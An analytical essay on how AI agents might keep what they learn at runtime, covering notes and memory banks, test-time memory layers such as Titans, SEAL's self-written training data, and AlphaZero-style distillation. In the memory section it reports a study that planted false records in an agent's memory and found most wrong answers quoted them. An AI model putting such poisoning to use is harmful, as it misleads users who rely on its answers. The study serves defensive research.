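An agent that works out the rules of a game loses them when the episode ends, unless something stores them. It also has far less data to learn from than SGD does. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese family of open-weight models, says that DeepSeek trained the larger version on 33 trillion tokens. That version can take in one million tokens at a time, so its training data would fill its input 33 million times.

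According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), that model also accepts a million tokens. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) cites a limit of 10 million tokens for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. An input that long would still hold less than one three-millionth of DeepSeek's training data.

Saving summaries between episodes would narrow the gap. Suppose an agent reads a million tokens in each episode and then writes a 1,000-token summary. After 1,000 episodes, the summaries would just fill its input and would cover a billion tokens of experience. The training run would still cover 33,000 times as many tokens. The summaries would also leave out 99.9% of the text the agent had read.

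Engineers have tried four main ways to make runtime learning last: written notes, layers that change while the model runs, training data that the model writes for itself, and a network trained on the results of a search.

### Notes and external memory

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes the usual design. An agent works through a series of tasks, retrieving relevant notes from a memory bank before each one. It attempts the task and receives a score. A language model then reads the record of the attempt, sometimes with the score, and updates the notes without changing any weights.

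Notes can hold parts of a world-model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) mentions PhysMem, which verifies physical principles and stores them for a robot to use in later decisions. Newer models also seem to make better use of notes. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that a file of notes improved the model's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's.

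But the gains may not last. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave coding agents a long series of grid puzzles and full control over their own notes:

| Model | Score without notes | Best score with notes | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
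| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Picking the highest of many scores exaggerates the peak. Even so, at the end only Claude Sonnet 5 was still doing better with notes than without them.

Rewriting the notes causes the trouble. In another experiment, the researchers chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes, then gave it the correct solutions and had it write lessons from them. It still solved all 19 when it drew the lessons from all the puzzles at once. When it instead revised the lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 after ten rounds. The model had merged lessons from puzzles that worked differently and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied.

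Keeping the original records of attempts often worked at least as well as turning them into lessons. On a set of tasks involving everyday apps, a Qwen model succeeded 66% of the time without memory and 73% with records of earlier attempts in its input. Three methods that turn attempts into lessons scored between 65% and 68%, although one reached 76% when it also had the correct answers.

This matters for claim (b), that the inner optimiser adds more lasting knowledge than training does. Stored records preserve the data, but the model still has to work out the general rules each time it reads the records. Writing the rules down would save that work, but today's models do this unreliably over long periods.

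Mistakes in memory also tend to stay there. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong values in an agent's memory. Failures rose by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted the planted record. By the end of the dialogue, 80% of the wrong values were still in memory. When other records supported the right answer, the wrong values raised failures by 10 points instead of 68, which is another reason to keep the originals.

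*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that an error can also spread into new memories. Suppose a note wrongly states that a door is always locked. The agent never tries the door, so its later records never contradict the note, and new notes written from those records may repeat the mistake.

### Layers that learn while the model runs

Notes pass through language, which limits what they can record. A model can instead store new information in part of its own network. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, put a small neural network inside a larger model to serve as its memory. The larger model turns each item of input into a key and a value, and the memory tries to produce the value from the key. The gradient of its error measures how surprising the item is. The memory's weights $M$ then change as follows:

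$$M_t = M_{t-1} + S_t, \qquad S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t)$$

The last term is an ordinary gradient step on the newest item, $x_t$. The term before it is momentum, which lets a surprising event also affect how the memory records what comes next. When $\eta$ is 0.5 and one item raises a weight by 2, the weight still rises by another 1 at the next step if the next item produces no error. A separate decay mechanism gradually clears old contents.

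Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni report that this design can handle inputs of more than two million tokens, and that it found a fact hidden in a long text more accurately than the alternatives they tested. Other researchers had difficulty reproducing the results. *Titans Revisited* (2025) attributes this to missing code and to design choices that the original paper left unclear.

A memory like this makes the episode longer, but what it learns still disappears at the end. *ATLAS* (2025) notes that typically nothing carries over to a new, unrelated text once the memory is cleared, and therefore prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test time training".

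Test-time training usually means temporarily changing some of a model's ordinary weights to suit one problem. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tried it on eight grid puzzles, using a Llama model with a billion weights. The model solved none of the puzzles when it was only given their examples in its input. The researchers then let it choose how to vary the examples and which training settings to use, and fine-tuned it accordingly. It solved the puzzle in 20% of attempts, which rose to 72.5% after reinforcement learning had taught it to make better choices. With settings designed by people, the model solved all eight, but the researchers had picked puzzles that it could solve with those settings.

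Each of these updates was used for only one puzzle, but other designs let updates build up for longer. The system in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) makes repeated small weight changes during an episode, each starting from the weights left by the last.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new long-term ones. Some components of these models never change after training, and others last only for one input. The paper proposes a model, HOPE, whose components update at a range of speeds. It also treats SGD with momentum as one optimiser inside another, because momentum stores a running summary of past gradients. On this view, training and runtime learning are similar processes that run at different speeds.

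Engineers could keep the runtime changes instead of discarding them, but new changes may then damage what the weights already store.

### Models that write their own training data

Fine-tuning works better on a model's inferences from a text than on the text alone, as Lampinen and colleagues found. Zweiger and colleagues went further and trained a model to write material that it would learn well from. Their method, SEAL, works like this:

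1. Show the model a passage and ask it to list statements that follow from it.
2. Fine-tune the model on those statements.
3. Ask the fine-tuned model questions about the passage, without showing it the passage.
4. Try several lists for each passage, then train the original model to write lists like the one that led to the best score.

They tested SEAL on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. It learned either from one passage at a time or from 200 passages together:

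| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own statements | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own statements, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL's training raised the score achieved with the model's statements by 7.3 points for one passage, but by only 2.8 points for 200. The method needs questions with known answers for every training passage. It is also slow, because testing each list of statements means fine-tuning a model, which took 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds of training, with 50 passages and five lists per passage, would take about four to six hours if the tests ran one after another.

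*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that a model could in principle write any program to change itself. In practice, SEAL and this follow-up let the model choose only the data and some of the settings. A fixed procedure, which in SEAL is ordinary fine-tuning, then updates the weights.

When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model repeatedly, it gradually got worse at questions about the earlier passages. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured this kind of forgetting more closely by training a Qwen model on 20 invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and one question was how to make solid Zorvathine liquid.

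The final model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts when the researchers taught each fact by repeating one statement in two formats, but 46% when they used 24 varied examples for each fact.

The variety mattered mainly in the later lessons. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten others. The model got 44% to 48% of questions about the first fact right when the ten later lessons were varied, compared with about 8% to 9% when they were repetitive. How the researchers taught the first fact made no clear difference.

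Forgetting also didn't always erase the fact. When the model could no longer answer any question about a fact it had been taught by repetition, the fact's statement had typically kept 69% of the log-probability it gained from that training. The later lessons seem to have made these facts harder to use.

Another way to limit forgetting is to keep training on some of the old data. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes turning a small collection of documents into a large synthetic one, then mixing in some of the original training data. But GPT-4, which was far more capable than the model being trained, wrote the synthetic text, so this experiment doesn't show a model improving itself.

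### Search followed by distillation

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, is the best-known example of using search to train a network. Given a position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A search uses both to explore many continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. After the game, SGD trains the network to predict the search's choices and the winner, so that it guides later searches better.

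The network's training is a form of distillation, which means training weights to reproduce directly what a slower process found. In 2017, Silver and colleagues measured how well AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, played with and without looking ahead. The full program scored 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, scored 3,055. That gap implies the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

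Distillation had still stored a great deal in the newer network. Without search, that network was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which scored 3,144 with search.

AlphaGo Zero had two advantages that most reasoners lack. Its programmers supplied the exact rules of Go, so the search ran in a perfect world-model. The end of each game also showed for certain who had won.

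Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar idea to language models that didn't know the rules. Their model had to push boxes onto targets in Sokoban and cross an icy grid in FrozenLake, given only a list of possible actions and a reward for succeeding. It made an attempt, received feedback, wrote a reflection on what to change, and used that reflection to try again. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the weights according to the rewards. In a separate step, the researchers trained the model to produce its successful second attempts straight away, without feedback or a reflection.

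They compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same total number of attempts per task. The table shows the average reward, where 1 is perfect. In the last column, the model saw its first attempt and tried again but didn't write a reflection:

| Model and task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Full method | Retrying without reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
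| Qwen, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, questions using a search tool | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Olmo, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Olmo, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olmo, questions using a search tool | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

About two-thirds of Qwen's large gain on Sokoban remained without reflection. That part came from giving the model a second try and training it on the successful attempts. On FrozenLake, however, retrying without reflection left Qwen well below ordinary reinforcement learning, so reflection was essential there.

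The full method also saved successful reflections for use in later episodes. This helped in some cases, but Olmo scored slightly higher on Sokoban without the saved reflections (0.24) than with them (0.20). Shi and colleagues suggest that a weaker model may save inaccurate reflections early on and then have trouble recovering from them.

### Training prompts and weights together

Distillation puts everything into the weights, but some knowledge may be easier to keep as text. In *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) combined reinforcement learning with a GEPA-like search for better instructions. In each round, the model attempts problems under several sets of instructions. SGD makes the more successful attempts under each set more likely, and a language model revises the best set using the attempts made under it.

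After training on problems from past mathematics competitions, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 38.8% on a harder set called BeyondAIME with reinforcement learning alone and 45.1% with the combined method. When both used the same amount of computation, the combined method still solved about 15% more problems. On a task that required searching for information, a different model scored 34.0% when only its instructions changed, 44.2% when only its weights changed and 48.6% when both did.

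Zhang, Chen and Stadie think the instructions store facts and strategies that are easy to put into words, while the weights store skills that depend on practice. Their examples fit this idea but don't test it directly.

Some of the instructions were wrong. One gave a formula for the largest number that always divides a certain kind of product. For the product of any four consecutive whole numbers, the formula gives 12, but the right answer is 24. Such a rule could survive because it often helped anyway. But people can find and correct a mistake in a written rule much more easily than one in the weights.

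A fixed copy of the language model revised the instructions, because letting the model in training write the revisions worked less well. The loop therefore improved the instructions and the trained model's weights, but not the copy that revised the instructions.

### Gradient descent as a partner

SEAL, AlphaZero and experiential reinforcement learning all use deliberation to produce better training targets and gradient descent to store them. In Sokoban, for example, a second attempt guided by feedback can supply the rare successes that reinforcement learning needs. Gradient descent then stores the solution, so the model can use it from the start of every later attempt.

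The arrangement can also improve the inner learner. SEAL rewards a model for writing statements that it learns well from, and Shi and colleagues gave each reflection the reward earned by the attempt that followed it. Like Shalev and colleagues' reflector, these examples support claim (c), that training would select for an inner optimiser, only where developers have designed the training to reward one.

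Training a model on its own conclusions is risky if nothing checks them. A false conclusion in the model's notes can affect any task that uses the notes, but engineers can delete the file. Once SGD has trained on the conclusion, the error is part of the weights and may influence the next round of training data. AlphaZero's training had game results as a check, and SEAL's had questions with known answers. Shi and colleagues trained only on second attempts that earned some reward, but their question-answering task gave partial credit, so the model could learn to repeat partly wrong answers.

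### More than one data point

Ruthenis conceded that SGD learns from every video in the training set, while the inner optimiser has only the current one. An agent can largely overcome this limit if it keeps records or if its developers train it on what it works out. For example, it could compare fires in several buildings and write down how people usually leave. It would still have much less data than a large training run uses, unless many copies pooled their experience.

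The objection still applies to the surveillance predictor. It keeps no notes, it loses its activations after each video, and its training targets come from the footage. If it infers something general about crowds while processing one video, SGD never trains on that inference and only reinforces whatever computation helped predict the frames. A memory like the one in *Titans* would let the predictor learn from a longer video, but the predictor would start again with the next one.

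Developers would therefore have to change the training set-up to make the inference last. If they used distillation, SGD would store the inner optimiser's discoveries, and both would have contributed to the lasting improvement. Notes are the clearest way for an inner optimiser to build up knowledge without SGD, but in the puzzle experiments the benefit of notes peaked and then declined.
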